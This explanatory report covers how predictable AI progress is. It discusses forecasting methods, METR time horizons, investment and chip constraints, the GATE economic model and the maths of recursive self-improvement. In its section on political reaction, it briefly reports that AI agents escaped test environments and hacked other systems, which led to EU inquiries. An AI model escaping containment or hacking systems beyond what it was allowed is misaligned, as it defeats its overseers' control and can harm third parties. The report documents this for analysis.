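# How far the course of AI can be predicted, and how to plan under the uncertainty

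## What would it mean to predict the course of AI?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds machines to do work that people do with their minds, such as writing, programming, planning or recognising what is in a picture. Most of today's leading systems are large language models, which learn from enormous amounts of text and then produce text and computer code. Companies increasingly run these models as agents, which carry out a job over many steps with tools such as a web browser or a code editor, instead of answering one question at a time.

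AI forecasting is the attempt to estimate what AI systems will be able to do and by when, who will use them, and what will change as a result. Forecasters survey researchers, run prediction markets, extend past trends and write detailed accounts of possible futures. Governments and firms want forecasts because they commit money and people years ahead. For example, a power station or medical degree begun today will be put to use in the 2030s, alongside the AI of that time.

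### What drives AI

A driver is a factor that speeds, slows or redirects AI's development or use. Nine come up again and again.

- Compute is the computing power that developers use to train and run AI systems.
- Algorithms are the methods that turn compute into ability, and better ones reach the same result with less of it.
- Data is the material from which systems learn, including human writing and, more and more, records that AI systems generate themselves.
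- Energy limits how many chips a data centre can run, and new power supplies take years to build.
- Capital pays for the chips, the buildings and the researchers, usually long before any revenue arrives.
- Adoption brings developers income and shows them where their systems fail.
- Regulation can delay a release, forbid a use or oblige a company to test its models.
- Geopolitics decides which countries can buy advanced chips, and whether governments cooperate on AI or race each other.
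- Public trust affects whether people accept AI at work or in a hospital, and what they ask of politicians.

For some of the factors that shape AI's course, there are decades of usable data. In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) estimate that the compute a dollar buys has grown about 1.5 times a year, investment in hardware about 2.5 times and the efficiency of algorithms about 3 times. Multiplying these rates gives 11.25, which they round down to tenfold yearly growth in "effective compute". Over ten years, that would be a factor of 10 billion. Each of the three rates is uncertain, so the product is more uncertain still. The researchers also consider the growth of compute easier to predict than how compute translates into abilities. Regulation, geopolitics and public trust have no comparable growth rates to extrapolate.

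Researchers do not agree on which input matters most. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, asked AI researchers to imagine the previous decade with only half as much of each of five inputs. Respondents thought a slower fall in the price of compute would have reduced progress the most, but they also gave substantial weight to funding, training data, algorithms and researchers' effort. The inputs also affect one another, as when income from adoption pays for more compute.

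### Capability, adoption and impact

People can forecast AI's capability (what AI systems can do), its adoption (how widely people use them) or its impact (what this changes in the economy and society). *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), written for the US research organisation RAND, makes nearly the same distinction. It gives the example of a computer scientist who predicts artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a system that can do most economically valuable work as well as people) by 2030, and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045. Both may be right, because the first is forecasting capability and the second is forecasting impact.

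There can be long gaps between capability, adoption and impact. American factories adopted electric power two to four decades before productivity rose across the sector, according to the research that Sarma and colleagues review. Software spreads faster than wiring, and ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, but having many users does not mean that companies have reorganised their work around the software. Cost, law, liability and habit can all delay the routine use of a capable system, so a forecast of capability does not give a date for adoption. Impact also depends on how firms use AI, since one may do the same work with fewer people and another may do more work with the same people. A model that is very good at breaking into computers could even do serious harm without wide adoption, if one small group used it.

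*AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), from the UK Government Office for Science, revises a set of scenarios from 2023 that treated job losses as part of AI adoption. The new version makes labour displacement a separate uncertainty, to avoid confusing how widely people use AI with how it affects jobs.

A survey by Grace and colleagues produced the best-known pair of AI forecasts that seem to contradict each other. In autumn 2023, they surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and journals, and the journal version came out in 2025. One group estimated when unaided machines would accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Another estimated when machines could do the same for every occupation, which the survey called full automation of labour. Grace and colleagues fitted a probability curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The average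 reached 50% in 2047 for all tasks and in 2116 for all occupations.

Grace and colleagues call the 69-year gap between these dates surprising and do not know its cause. Both questions contained the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption", so both were about capability, and an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks. Sarma and colleagues describe the 2116 figure as one that requires economic deployment, which conflicts with that instruction. Some respondents may have had adoption in mind anyway. It may also have mattered that the occupation group first considered particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, or that only the task group was told to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

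Smaller changes in wording also affected the answers. Respondents who named the year for a given probability put a 50% chance of AI doing all tasks 17 years away, while those who gave the probability for a given year put it 34 years away. The combined date was 13 years earlier than in a similar survey in 2022. The survey is a valuable record of what AI researchers believed in late 2023, but neither 2047 nor 2116 is reliable enough to base a plan on.

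### One question in four forms

A firm that wants to know how much software work AI will do in 2030 first has to decide how to measure it. One workable measure is the share of the world's software work, counted in the hours skilled people would need to do it, that AI agents complete without help. The choice of measure matters because agents are much better at some parts of the job than at others. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's agents succeed on their own in 79% of tasks that involve monitoring a training run, and in 25% of tasks that involve writing code for the systems that serve its models to users.

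With the quantity settled, a forecaster can answer in four ways. The numbers here are invented.

| Form | Answer |
|---|---|
| Point forecast | Agents will do 60% of software work in 2030. |
| Probability range | There is an 80% chance that the share in 2030 will lie between 25% and 90%. |
| Conditional forecast | If agents can finish week-long tasks four times out of five by the end of 2028, there is a 70% chance that the share in 2030 will exceed 60%. |
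| Scenario | Agents write nearly all new code by 2029. After two expensive failures at banks, insurers insist that an engineer check every change, and the share that agents complete without help sticks near 40%. |

A point forecast is a single value, which is easy to remember but almost certain to be wrong. A reader cannot tell from it whether another outcome, such as 40%, would surprise the forecaster. A range shows how uncertain the forecaster is, though a wide one may disappoint a finance director.

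A conditional forecast concerns one thing on the assumption that another happens. Here it separates a question about technology from a question about how firms and customers respond, so two people who disagree about the technology can still agree about the response. But if the condition is never met, nobody finds out whether the forecaster was right. An unconditional forecast has to account for every possible development, including a war over chip factories or a collapse in investment. The survey date of 2047 is conditional because it assumes undisrupted science, and quoting it without that assumption misstates the forecast.

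A scenario is a coherent account of one possible future, usually without a probability. The Government Office for Science wrote five scenarios for 2030 and deliberately did not say how likely they were. A scenario is useful if it shows that a plan would fail in that future, even if that future never happens.

### Risk, deep uncertainty and calibration

An insurer that covers a million houses against fire does not know which will burn, but it knows fairly well how many will. The insurer faces risk, which means that the outcome is unknown but the probabilities are not seriously disputed. Under deep uncertainty, people cannot agree on the probabilities, or on the model that would yield them. Time resolves some of this uncertainty, so the Government Office for Science slightly overstates the case when it holds that more data and more calculation cannot resolve it.

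Experts have disagreed widely, for example, about when AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, a short list of famous mathematical questions that each carry a million-dollar reward. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2025 survey in which one quarter of the experts gave AI an 81% chance of solving one by 2040, while another quarter gave it only 30%. They had much the same evidence but no common model for turning it into a number. In the 2023 survey, researchers had estimated that this was 27 years away. Zvi recounts in *AI #196*, a weekly review of AI news, that Anthropic's AI model Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the problems on the list, in November 2026.

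Forecasters are tested by their calibration, the match between their stated probabilities and how often the events occur, because even a good forecaster is sometimes surprised. If someone gives a 70% chance to each of a hundred events, about seventy of them should happen. A useful forecast must also be informative. Someone who gives every day the long-run average chance of rain may be perfectly calibrated but can't tell anyone which days are more likely to be wet. Measuring calibration takes many forecasts with known outcomes, and there is no such record for the arrival of AGI. Sarma and colleagues find good calibration on the forecasting platform Metaculus for questions that have already closed, but they warn that skill on short, well-defined questions may not carry over to unprecedented events decades away.

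### The time horizon

Many recent forecasts of capability rest on one measure. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced it at METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR pays professionals to do a set of tasks and times them, runs an AI agent on the same tasks, and fits a curve to the agent's successes and failures. In simplified form, the chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t* is

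p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where *h* is the 50% horizon and *b* sets how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer. With *h* at four hours and *b* at 1, the agent has even odds on a four-hour task and an 80% chance on a one-hour task. The fourfold gap is realistic. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) puts the delay between 50% and 80% success on the same work at two doublings of the horizon, or 14 months at the pace of that time.

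Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024. According to figures collected in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026), it rose from 4 minutes for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, to 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. That is one doubling in under five months, on average.

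The 12 hours in a 12-hour horizon is the time people need for a task, though people often misread it as the time an agent works alone. Agents usually finish much faster than people do. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and have clear instructions and results that a computer can check. The people METR times are new to the task, so a task that takes them two hours may take far less time for someone who knows the project. Agents also fail half of their attempts at tasks as long as their horizon. On tasks of roughly two hours, OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest, so an employer cannot count on a second try to fix a failure.

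The measure is also least reliable for long tasks, where forecasters most need it. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, and METR now calls any value above 16 hours unreliable with the tasks behind these figures. In January, METR (2026) had actual human timings for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and relied on estimates for the rest. Some doublings are also harder to achieve than others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and found that difficulty for AI barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains.

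Records from real work suggest a larger discount. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam calculates that agents reach 80% success on tasks of about 16 minutes inside OpenAI and 9 minutes inside Google, and that estimates from the benchmark trend are more than thirty times higher. The OpenAI figure includes Naam's own correction for faulty tasks and tools, and staff familiar with their projects work faster than METR's newcomers. These differences in measurement explain part of the gap, but it is still too big to ignore.

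This limits what the trend can contribute to the software question. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of coding agents, extends the trend to estimate when the horizon would reach a working day, week, month and year, and gives a range for each date. The ranges reflect differences among the models in the sample but not errors in METR's tasks. The paper presents the dates as what follows if the trend continues, not as a forecast of when agents will replace software products. A firm that uses them to forecast adoption must also assume something about how capability leads to adoption.

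### Where AI stands in December 2026

AI progress is fast, and fastest on tasks where a computer can check the answer. In METR's update of 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude that capabilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff judged none of the AI-designed evaluations in that study useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. At OpenAI, agents' estimated success on research tasks of two to four hours doubled from 23% in March to 46% in October. People there still set the priorities, and Fortune (2026) reported in September that more than half of the successful tasks on which agents spent four to eight hours had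 needed at least one human intervention. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimates that Anthropic's models have improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, mostly because AI helps with the research.

### What a planner needs from a forecast

Few decisions depend on the year in which machines will outperform people at everything. Some require only a forecast of direction. For example, a firm that believes agents will keep getting better at routine code can already stop training people to write only that kind of code. Decisions about quantity, such as how many graduates to hire or how much computing capacity to rent, require a forecast range, because the expensive mistakes happen when the outcome falls near either end of it.

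When preparation is slow, a prediction is useful for setting a date by which to act. For example, a firm might need two years to retrain its programmers and see a 20% chance that demand for their current skills will collapse by the end of 2029. If it wants to be ready for that case, it must start by the end of 2027, regardless of what it expects for 2035.

A firm that can wait needs a signpost, which is an observable measure, chosen in advance, that triggers a review or a change of plan when it crosses a set threshold. Sarma and colleagues suggest two for governments: AI systems that complete software projects of several weeks on their own, and AI that automates more than half of AI research. They say security measures should respond to what AI can do, while jobs policy can respond to what happens in the labour market. A software company can take its signpost from its own records, such as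 the share of tasks that would take an engineer four to eight hours and that agents finish without help. At OpenAI that share rose from 13% to 35% between March and October.

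## How do money, chips, adoption and politics affect one another?

Money, chips, adoption and politics affect one another through feedback loops, in which a change has effects that either strengthen it (a reinforcing loop) or weaken it (a balancing loop). In the main reinforcing loop, better AI systems bring in revenue and make investors confident, investors pay for chips and data centres, and developers use these to build better systems. Shortages, slow adoption by customers and worried governments counteract this loop.

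### The investment loop, link by link

The leading developers' revenue has grown extremely fast. *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the AI industry, reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $47 billion in May 2026. OpenAI's had passed $25 billion by February. Annualised revenue is recent revenue scaled up to a year, so for a company growing this quickly it far exceeds actual revenue over the past twelve months. Disclosed revenue is fairly easy to count, but it is harder to say how much of the growth came from better models, since prices, new products and sales staff matter too.

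Investors also act on revenue they only expect. Anthropic announced in November 2025 that it would invest $50 billion in American computing infrastructure, when its annualised revenue was still below $9 billion. Epoch AI traced nearly $50 billion of debt connected with the project, and lenders agreed to much of it before Anthropic's revenue jumped. The interest rates are a rough measure of the lenders' confidence. They receive 5.75% on the largest part of the debt for chips, which the supplier Broadcom partly guarantees. They receive 8.5% on a smaller part, because it has no guarantee and they would be repaid last after a default. Lenders were willing to lend on the expectation that Anthropic would grow, but most also wanted a guarantee from a more established company.

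The next link, from capital to data centres, is the best measured, because listed companies must report what they spend. The hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest data centres, had combined capital spending of $156.1 billion in the first quarter of 2026, up from $140.6 billion in the quarter before, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Epoch AI had projected $155.1 billion in February, so this spending is predictable a few months ahead. AI developers' own spending is growing faster. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in the whole of 2023.

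Counting the chips takes more guesswork. Epoch AI converts each type of chip into a number of H100s, the most common Nvidia chip in 2023 and 2024, based on operations per second. This works for raw computing power, but a chip's usefulness for running agents also depends on its memory and its connections to other chips. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, while the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold. It is also unclear who uses the chips. Epoch AI could only narrow Google DeepMind's share at the end of 2025 to between 1 million and 2.5 million H100-equivalents.

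The link from chips back to better systems is the hardest to measure. Researchers have found that models improve predictably with increases in model size, training data and compute, relationships known as scaling laws. Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) note in *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, an OECD working paper, that the compute used to train leading models has more than quadrupled each year since 2010. They also warn that scaling laws are patterns in past data and may weaken or stop holding.

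AI progress can speed up even when growth in the chip supply slows. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one capabilities index, and since April 2024 the best score has risen almost twice as fast as in the two years before. Growth in the supply of new chips slowed at about the same time, so anyone forecasting progress from chip sales alone would have expected it to slow in 2024. The most likely explanation is that developers moved to models that reason step by step before they answer, and trained them more by trial and reward. The time developers need to put new chips to use may also have contributed.

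### Physical limits

In October 2026, Epoch AI found that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling about every nine months. In 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, it had grown about sixfold. There are signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

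More spending cannot immediately increase the supply of a part that factories are already making as fast as they can. According to Epoch AI, two things limited the production of AI chips in 2025: high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor, and advanced packaging, which joins the two into one unit. The supply of processors was not a limit. Memory's share of the cost of an AI chip's components has risen from 52% in early 2024 to 63%. Some of that increase may come from chips that carry more memory, but scarcity also creates a balancing loop, in which companies bid up the price of memory as they order more chips, so each dollar buys less computing power.

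Electricity is another constraint. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimates that AI computing worldwide draws tens of gigawatts, comparable to what the state of New York uses. A typical one-gigawatt data centre costs $38 billion before it opens, and it needs a large grid connection, permits and electrical equipment, all of which take time to get. Anthropic spread its project over five sites with several developers, partly because each developer already controlled some of these.

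Demand for AI services seems to be growing faster than supply. One informal Epoch AI analysis measures both in tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. It estimates that the world's capacity to produce tokens grows three- to fourfold a year, while demand grows about tenfold. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that the cost of compute was falling steeply but usage was rising even faster, so total spending went up. Economists call this the Jevons paradox, after a nineteenth-century observation that more efficient steam engines led Britain to burn more coal.

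Money could also become harder to raise. In June, Epoch AI calculated that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. Companies in that position must borrow, sell shares or draw on savings to keep building. High spending can also put investors off. Axios, citing Bloomberg, reported that OpenAI's heavy spending on compute had reduced demand for its shares, while investors preferred the more careful Anthropic.

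The leading developers can grow faster than the chip supply for a while by buying a larger share of the world's AI compute, most of which probably goes to other uses now. That share cannot rise indefinitely. Once it stops rising, as Epoch AI points out, the whole build-out would have to accelerate to keep them growing as fast, and the world already spends nearly $1 trillion a year on it.

### Slow adoption

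Most companies have been much slower to adopt AI than the developers' revenue might suggest. A quarter of US businesses use AI, according to a Census Bureau survey that Fortune reported in December 2026 in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*. The share is above 60% among computing and publishing firms. McKinsey's survey *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, found that 37% of companies reported any effect of AI on their operating profit, the same share as before.

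Revenue can multiply while adoption rises gradually. One explanation is that customers who already use AI are using far more of it. Within OpenAI, the value of coding agents' work for researchers has recently doubled about every month, according to Epoch AI. An agent working through a long programming task uses many more tokens than a person asking a chatbot a few questions, so a few software teams can bring in more revenue than many occasional users.

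For now, this makes the investment loop less dependent on the average business than people often assume. But heavy users will keep increasing their budgets only if the work is worth more than it costs, and developers will eventually need customers outside software. If most firms still see no effect on profit by then, revenue growth will slow, lenders will become more cautious and developers will order fewer chips. This balancing loop would have a long delay, because builders commit money to data centres years before anyone knows how many customers there will be.

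The current level of investment makes sense only if a great deal of adoption is coming. Windfall Trust's *Brief #13*, a newsletter on the economics of AI, describes a calculation that assumes AI firms' spending plans are rational and works out what the firms must expect. They must expect productivity in the AI sector to rise by about 170%, and US or world output to grow by 2030 by an amount the newsletter gives as 5 to 58 percentage points of GDP. It calls the lowest figure the most useful for decisions. The calculation shows what investors would have to believe, and they could be wrong.

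The Census figure is better evidence than the McKinsey figure of how many firms have adopted AI, though it counts a firm that uses a chatbot once every two weeks the same as one that has rebuilt its business around agents. The McKinsey figure depends on managers' ability to tell how AI affected their profits. Neither survey measures how much work AI does inside each firm, which matters most for forecasting revenue.

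### Political reaction

An incident can lead to a restriction that reduces revenue or delays a release. This is also a balancing loop, and it worked differently in two cases from autumn 2026.

On 11 November, California barred the driverless cars of Waymo, a robotaxi company, from freeways. Several cars had entered a construction closure, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo then paused its driverless freeway rides nationwide, as Fortune reported that month in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...*. The company says that nobody was hurt. In Waymo's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. California restricted them anyway after a few alarming incidents, so a forecaster who followed only the crash rate would have missed the restriction. The damage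 to the business was limited because the cars kept running on city streets, where they give more than half a million rides a week.

The other case moved more slowly and could affect a much larger part of the industry. Anthropic and OpenAI had both disclosed that AI agents escaped test environments and hacked other systems. By mid-October the European Commission had asked both companies how they contain and test their models, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports*. On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as soon as that month, according to Reuters. Since August, the EU's AI Act has allowed the Commission to restrict a model's access to the European market and to fine its provider up to 3% of global turnover, or €15 million if that is more. Some lawyers argue that a research exemption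 covers this kind of testing, so the companies may face no penalty.

An investigation can slow AI development even if it ends without a fine, for example by leading a developer to postpone a release or a lender to ask for a higher interest rate. But political reaction can also speed AI up. A government that sees AI as a contest with a rival country may respond to the same incident by giving its own companies more money and computing power. Forecasters therefore have to guess the direction of the effect as well as its size, whereas with a memory shortage they already know the direction. Counting investigations, bans and fines also doesn't show how much investment they prevented.

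### GATE: a model of the whole loop

Few models try to combine AI and the wider economy. The most detailed public attempt is Epoch AI's Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, which *GATE* (2025) describes in full. It has three modules, each passing its results to the next.

| Module | What enters | What leaves |
|---|---|---|
| AI development | Spending on chips, chip research and software research | A stock of effective compute |
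| Automation | Effective compute, divided between training AI systems and running them | The share of work tasks that AI can do, and the number of "digital workers" on each task |
| Wider economy | Human workers, digital workers, buildings and machines | Output, part of which returns to the first module as investment |

In the first module, effective compute is the computing power of all chips multiplied by the efficiency of the software that runs on them:

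C = Q × S

Here *Q* is the chips' computing power and *S* is software efficiency. Under the default settings, 30% of existing computing power is lost each year as chips fail or become obsolete, and software efficiency initially grows by 70% a year. Better software improves every chip already installed, while a better chip design helps only with new purchases.

The second module calculates how much work AI can automate with a given amount of compute. In it, AI can do 10% of tasks at the start and all of them once effective training compute reaches 10^36.5 operations, about 60 billion times the largest training run at the beginning of 2025. Between a threshold and that point, each tenfold increase in compute automates roughly another 15% of all tasks. To get the number of digital workers on a task, the module divides the compute available for running AI on that task by the amount needed to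 match one person.

The third module combines their work with that of people. It treats tasks as complements, so plenty of one cannot fully make up for a lack of another. With the default settings, unlimited AI labour for a third of all tasks would raise the economy's total labour input only 1.9-fold if the people who used to do those tasks stopped working, or 2.8-fold if they all moved to the remaining tasks. An imaginary planner then divides output among consumption, ordinary investment and AI to give people the most valuable consumption over time. More automation makes AI a better investment and provides more output to invest, which leads to further automation.

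The model's short-run results are plainly far too high. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) reports that the optimal investment in AI for 2025 was $25 trillion in the model. Axios put the hyperscalers' expected spending for 2026 at nearly $700 billion, less than 3% of that. The model also predicted that the world economy would grow by 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho consider extremely unlikely.

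Potlogea and Ho tested several assumptions that might slow AI investment and economic growth. When they assumed that AI companies capture only part of the value of their research, investment in the first year barely changed. Investor doubt had a much larger effect. If investors also gave a 50% chance that AI could never automate more than 30% of tasks, the first year's AI investment fell from 24% of world output to about 15%. Even after Potlogea and Ho added a ban on workers changing tasks, the economy was growing 12% a year by the time AI could do 40% of tasks.

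Several assumptions matter more than these. The estimate of the compute needed for full automation comes from rough comparisons with the human brain and with evolution, and its plausible range runs from 10^33 to 10^41 operations, a factor of 100 million. GATE also assumes that capability depends only on compute and software, and that the economy uses a capable system as soon as it is profitable, which removes the long gap between capability and adoption. Epoch AI acknowledges that the model lets AI replace people in every task without robots, although many tasks would require them.

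Potlogea and Ho take the gap between the model's $25 trillion and actual investment as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI. They also list other explanations, including future regulation and taxes, and say they cannot tell which is most important. The gap seems at least as likely to come from constraints the model leaves out as from a mistake by nearly every investor.

Epoch AI says GATE's results are conditional forecasts, not Epoch's own predictions. They are more useful for learning which links between factors matter than for predicting dates.

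GATE leaves out some of the forces that matter most in practice. It does not model competition between companies, limits on training data, technical progress outside AI, public trust or accidents. A user can impose a tax on chips or a cap on training runs, but events in the model cannot lead a government to introduce either. The economist Ben Golub, who reviewed GATE for Epoch AI, points out that AI research carries risks such as political instability, biological hazards and the loss of control of weapons. Because developers would not bear all the harm themselves, he thinks slower development might be better for society.

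### What a year's delay in chips would do

Suppose a blockade or an earthquake delays every new AI chip by a year, so data centres receive none for twelve months. A real shortage would probably be milder, but the extreme case simplifies the arithmetic.

Set today's effective compute at 100. In a normal year, computing capacity might grow 2.6-fold, as it did recently, and software efficiency by GATE's 70%, which would bring the total to 442. Without deliveries, 30% of the old capacity drops out and better software improves the rest:

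100 × 0.7 × 1.7 = 119

The world would have about 27% of the effective compute it had expected, which is still slightly more than it had before the shock, and would be ten to eleven months behind schedule. The 30% loss rate comes from a supercomputer that ran from 2012 to 2019, so today's chips may fail faster or more slowly.

Several things would limit the damage. In GATE, the share of tasks that AI can do rises with the logarithm of compute, so if training shrank in proportion, that share would be at most about nine percentage points lower than planned. Leading developers could outbid other users for existing chips and let models work longer on each problem, which can replace some training. Revenue would fall less than capacity, because customers already want more than developers can supply and many would pay higher prices. The three-quarters of US businesses that do not use AI would see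 little effect.

Finance could make the shock worse. Anthropic's chip lenders release money in stages as equipment arrives, so it would not owe much for chips it had not received. But rent on the data centres starts when the buildings are ready, so someone would have to pay it even if the chips were late. If revenue growth then disappointed investors, they would charge more for loans, and developers would cut their orders. Chip factories take 1.6 to 2.2 years to build, so a factory postponed during the shortage could still be unfinished three years later.

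Catching up would also be expensive. Under GATE's default settings, expanding the stock of chips by half within a year costs 1.9 times the normal price of the entire existing stock. Doubling the stock within a year costs ten times that price, so twice as many new chips cost more than five times as much. How steeply costs rise is the modellers' judgement, but the chip industry does depend on specialised machines and materials that suppliers cannot quickly make more of.

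The shortage would therefore set AI progress back by somewhat less than a year if investors stayed confident, but the delay could last much longer than the shortage if they didn't. The calculation also assumes that software keeps improving at its usual rate without new chips. Researchers need chips to test their ideas, and AI systems now do a growing share of that research, so a shortage could slow software too.

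## What happens when AI speeds up AI research?

When AI systems improve AI software, the better software makes them more productive researchers, and they can then improve it further. This reinforcing loop needs no new chips, power stations or customers, so a developer can put a better model to work on its successor almost at once. Long-range forecasts depend on this loop more than on any other. Two forecasters can agree about chips and spending up to 2035 and still disagree enormously about what AI will be like that year, because one expects the loop to speed up and the other expects it to fade.

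*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) uses "intelligence explosion" to mean an acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. Many people speak instead of "recursive self-improvement", by which, METR (2026) points out, some mean any feedback from AI to AI research, others full automation of that research, and others growth that keeps accelerating. There is now good evidence of feedback, but much less evidence that growth will keep accelerating.

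### How r decides whether progress speeds up

Researchers measure the strength of the loop with a number called r. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) defines r as the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Software efficiency is roughly how much useful AI work a developer gets from a fixed amount of compute. Cumulative effort is all the research done so far, so 200 people working for one year add as much as 100 people working for two.

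Suppose that compute stays fixed and AI does all the research, so that monthly research effort is proportional to the level of software. Three steps then give the time each doubling takes.

1. To double software once, the developer must multiply cumulative effort by 2^(1/r).
2. The next doubling multiplies cumulative effort by the same factor again, so it takes 2^(1/r) times as much additional effort as the one before.
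3. Software is now twice as good, so the AI researchers supply effort twice as fast.

Dividing the extra effort by the extra speed gives the ratio between one doubling time and the one before:

2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

Each doubling takes 0.89 times as long as the previous one if r is 1.2, and 1.19 times as long if r is 0.8. The table shows the effect over ten doublings, assuming the first takes three months. Ten doublings make software about a thousand times as efficient.

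| r | Each doubling compared with the one before | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.19 times as long | 14 months | 6.2 years |
| 1 | The same | 3 months | 2.5 years |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times as long | 1 month | 1.6 years |

When r is below 1, software keeps improving but ever more slowly, and it still improves a thousandfold in about six years. With r at 1.2, the doubling times shrink so fast that software would double infinitely many times within 27 or 28 months. That is impossible, so r must fall at some point. Genewein and colleagues expect frictions to bend such a curve into an S shape, but say nobody knows where the bend will come. Davidson and Houlden assume that r falls steadily as software approaches its limits, which they place between 6 and 16 tenfold improvements beyond the first AI that can do all AI research.

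The simple formula also leaves out the work that researchers duplicate when they work at the same time. Davidson and Houlden multiply the exponent by a number *p* to account for this and for the limited value of labour without more compute. Their median assumptions put *p* at 0.3, which changes the ratios from 0.89 and 1.19 to 0.97 and 1.05. The dividing line is still 1, but an observer would need many doublings to tell which side of it the ratio was on.

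### Why nobody can yet say whether r is above 1

Davidson and Houlden reached their best guess for r, 1.2, by making five adjustments to 1.4, an estimate for image-recognition software. They doubled it to 2.8 because more efficient training also produces more capable models, then raised it to 4 to include improvements that developers make after the main training run. They lowered it to 3 because compute for experiments would stop growing, and to 1.7 because researchers would no longer get ever-larger computers on which to find easy gains. Finally, they lowered it to 1.2 because they expect improvements to become harder to find as software matures. Each adjustment is larger than the gap between 1.2 and 1. Their range for r runs from 0.4 to 3.6, and they give about a 60% chance that progress would keep speeding up, at least at first, once AI does all the research.

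History is a poor guide because research inputs and algorithmic efficiency grew together. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, assume that research staff, compute for experiments and algorithmic efficiency each tripled every year. Efficiency then grew as fast as research effort, which gives a return of 1, the dividing line. But they also list other estimates of efficiency growth, including 2.5-fold a year for the largest training runs and tenfold a year when all software improvements are counted. With the same growth in effort, those would give returns of about 0.8 and 2.1. This return treats compute as part of research effort, so it is not quite the same as r, but it is uncertain for the same reasons.

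Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. They calculate that if r stayed that high and nothing else limited progress, the pace of progress would increase tenfold within about a year and a half. But these estimates come from years in which compute grew quickly, while r is supposed to describe what happens when research labour multiplies and compute stays fixed, which nobody has yet observed.

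### What could slow the loop

AI systems that do research need chips to run and more chips for their experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

How much limited compute would slow AI research depends on whether clever researchers can make do with fewer experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure this with data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. According to Chan and colleagues, the limited data suggest that software improvements alone could not produce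 an intelligence explosion if useful experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs. If small experiments can predict what will work at full scale, compute limits progress much less.

In Davidson and Houlden's model, such brakes can be strong without stopping the loop. They imagine replacing each human researcher with 30 equally able AI systems that think 30 times as fast, which supplies 900 times as much labour. Under their median assumptions, this makes software progress only 15 times as fast. Their simulations use a more cautious median of 8 times, with a range from 2 to 32. They find about a 60% chance that the loop fits more than three years of AI progress into one year, and about a 20% chance that it fits in more than ten.

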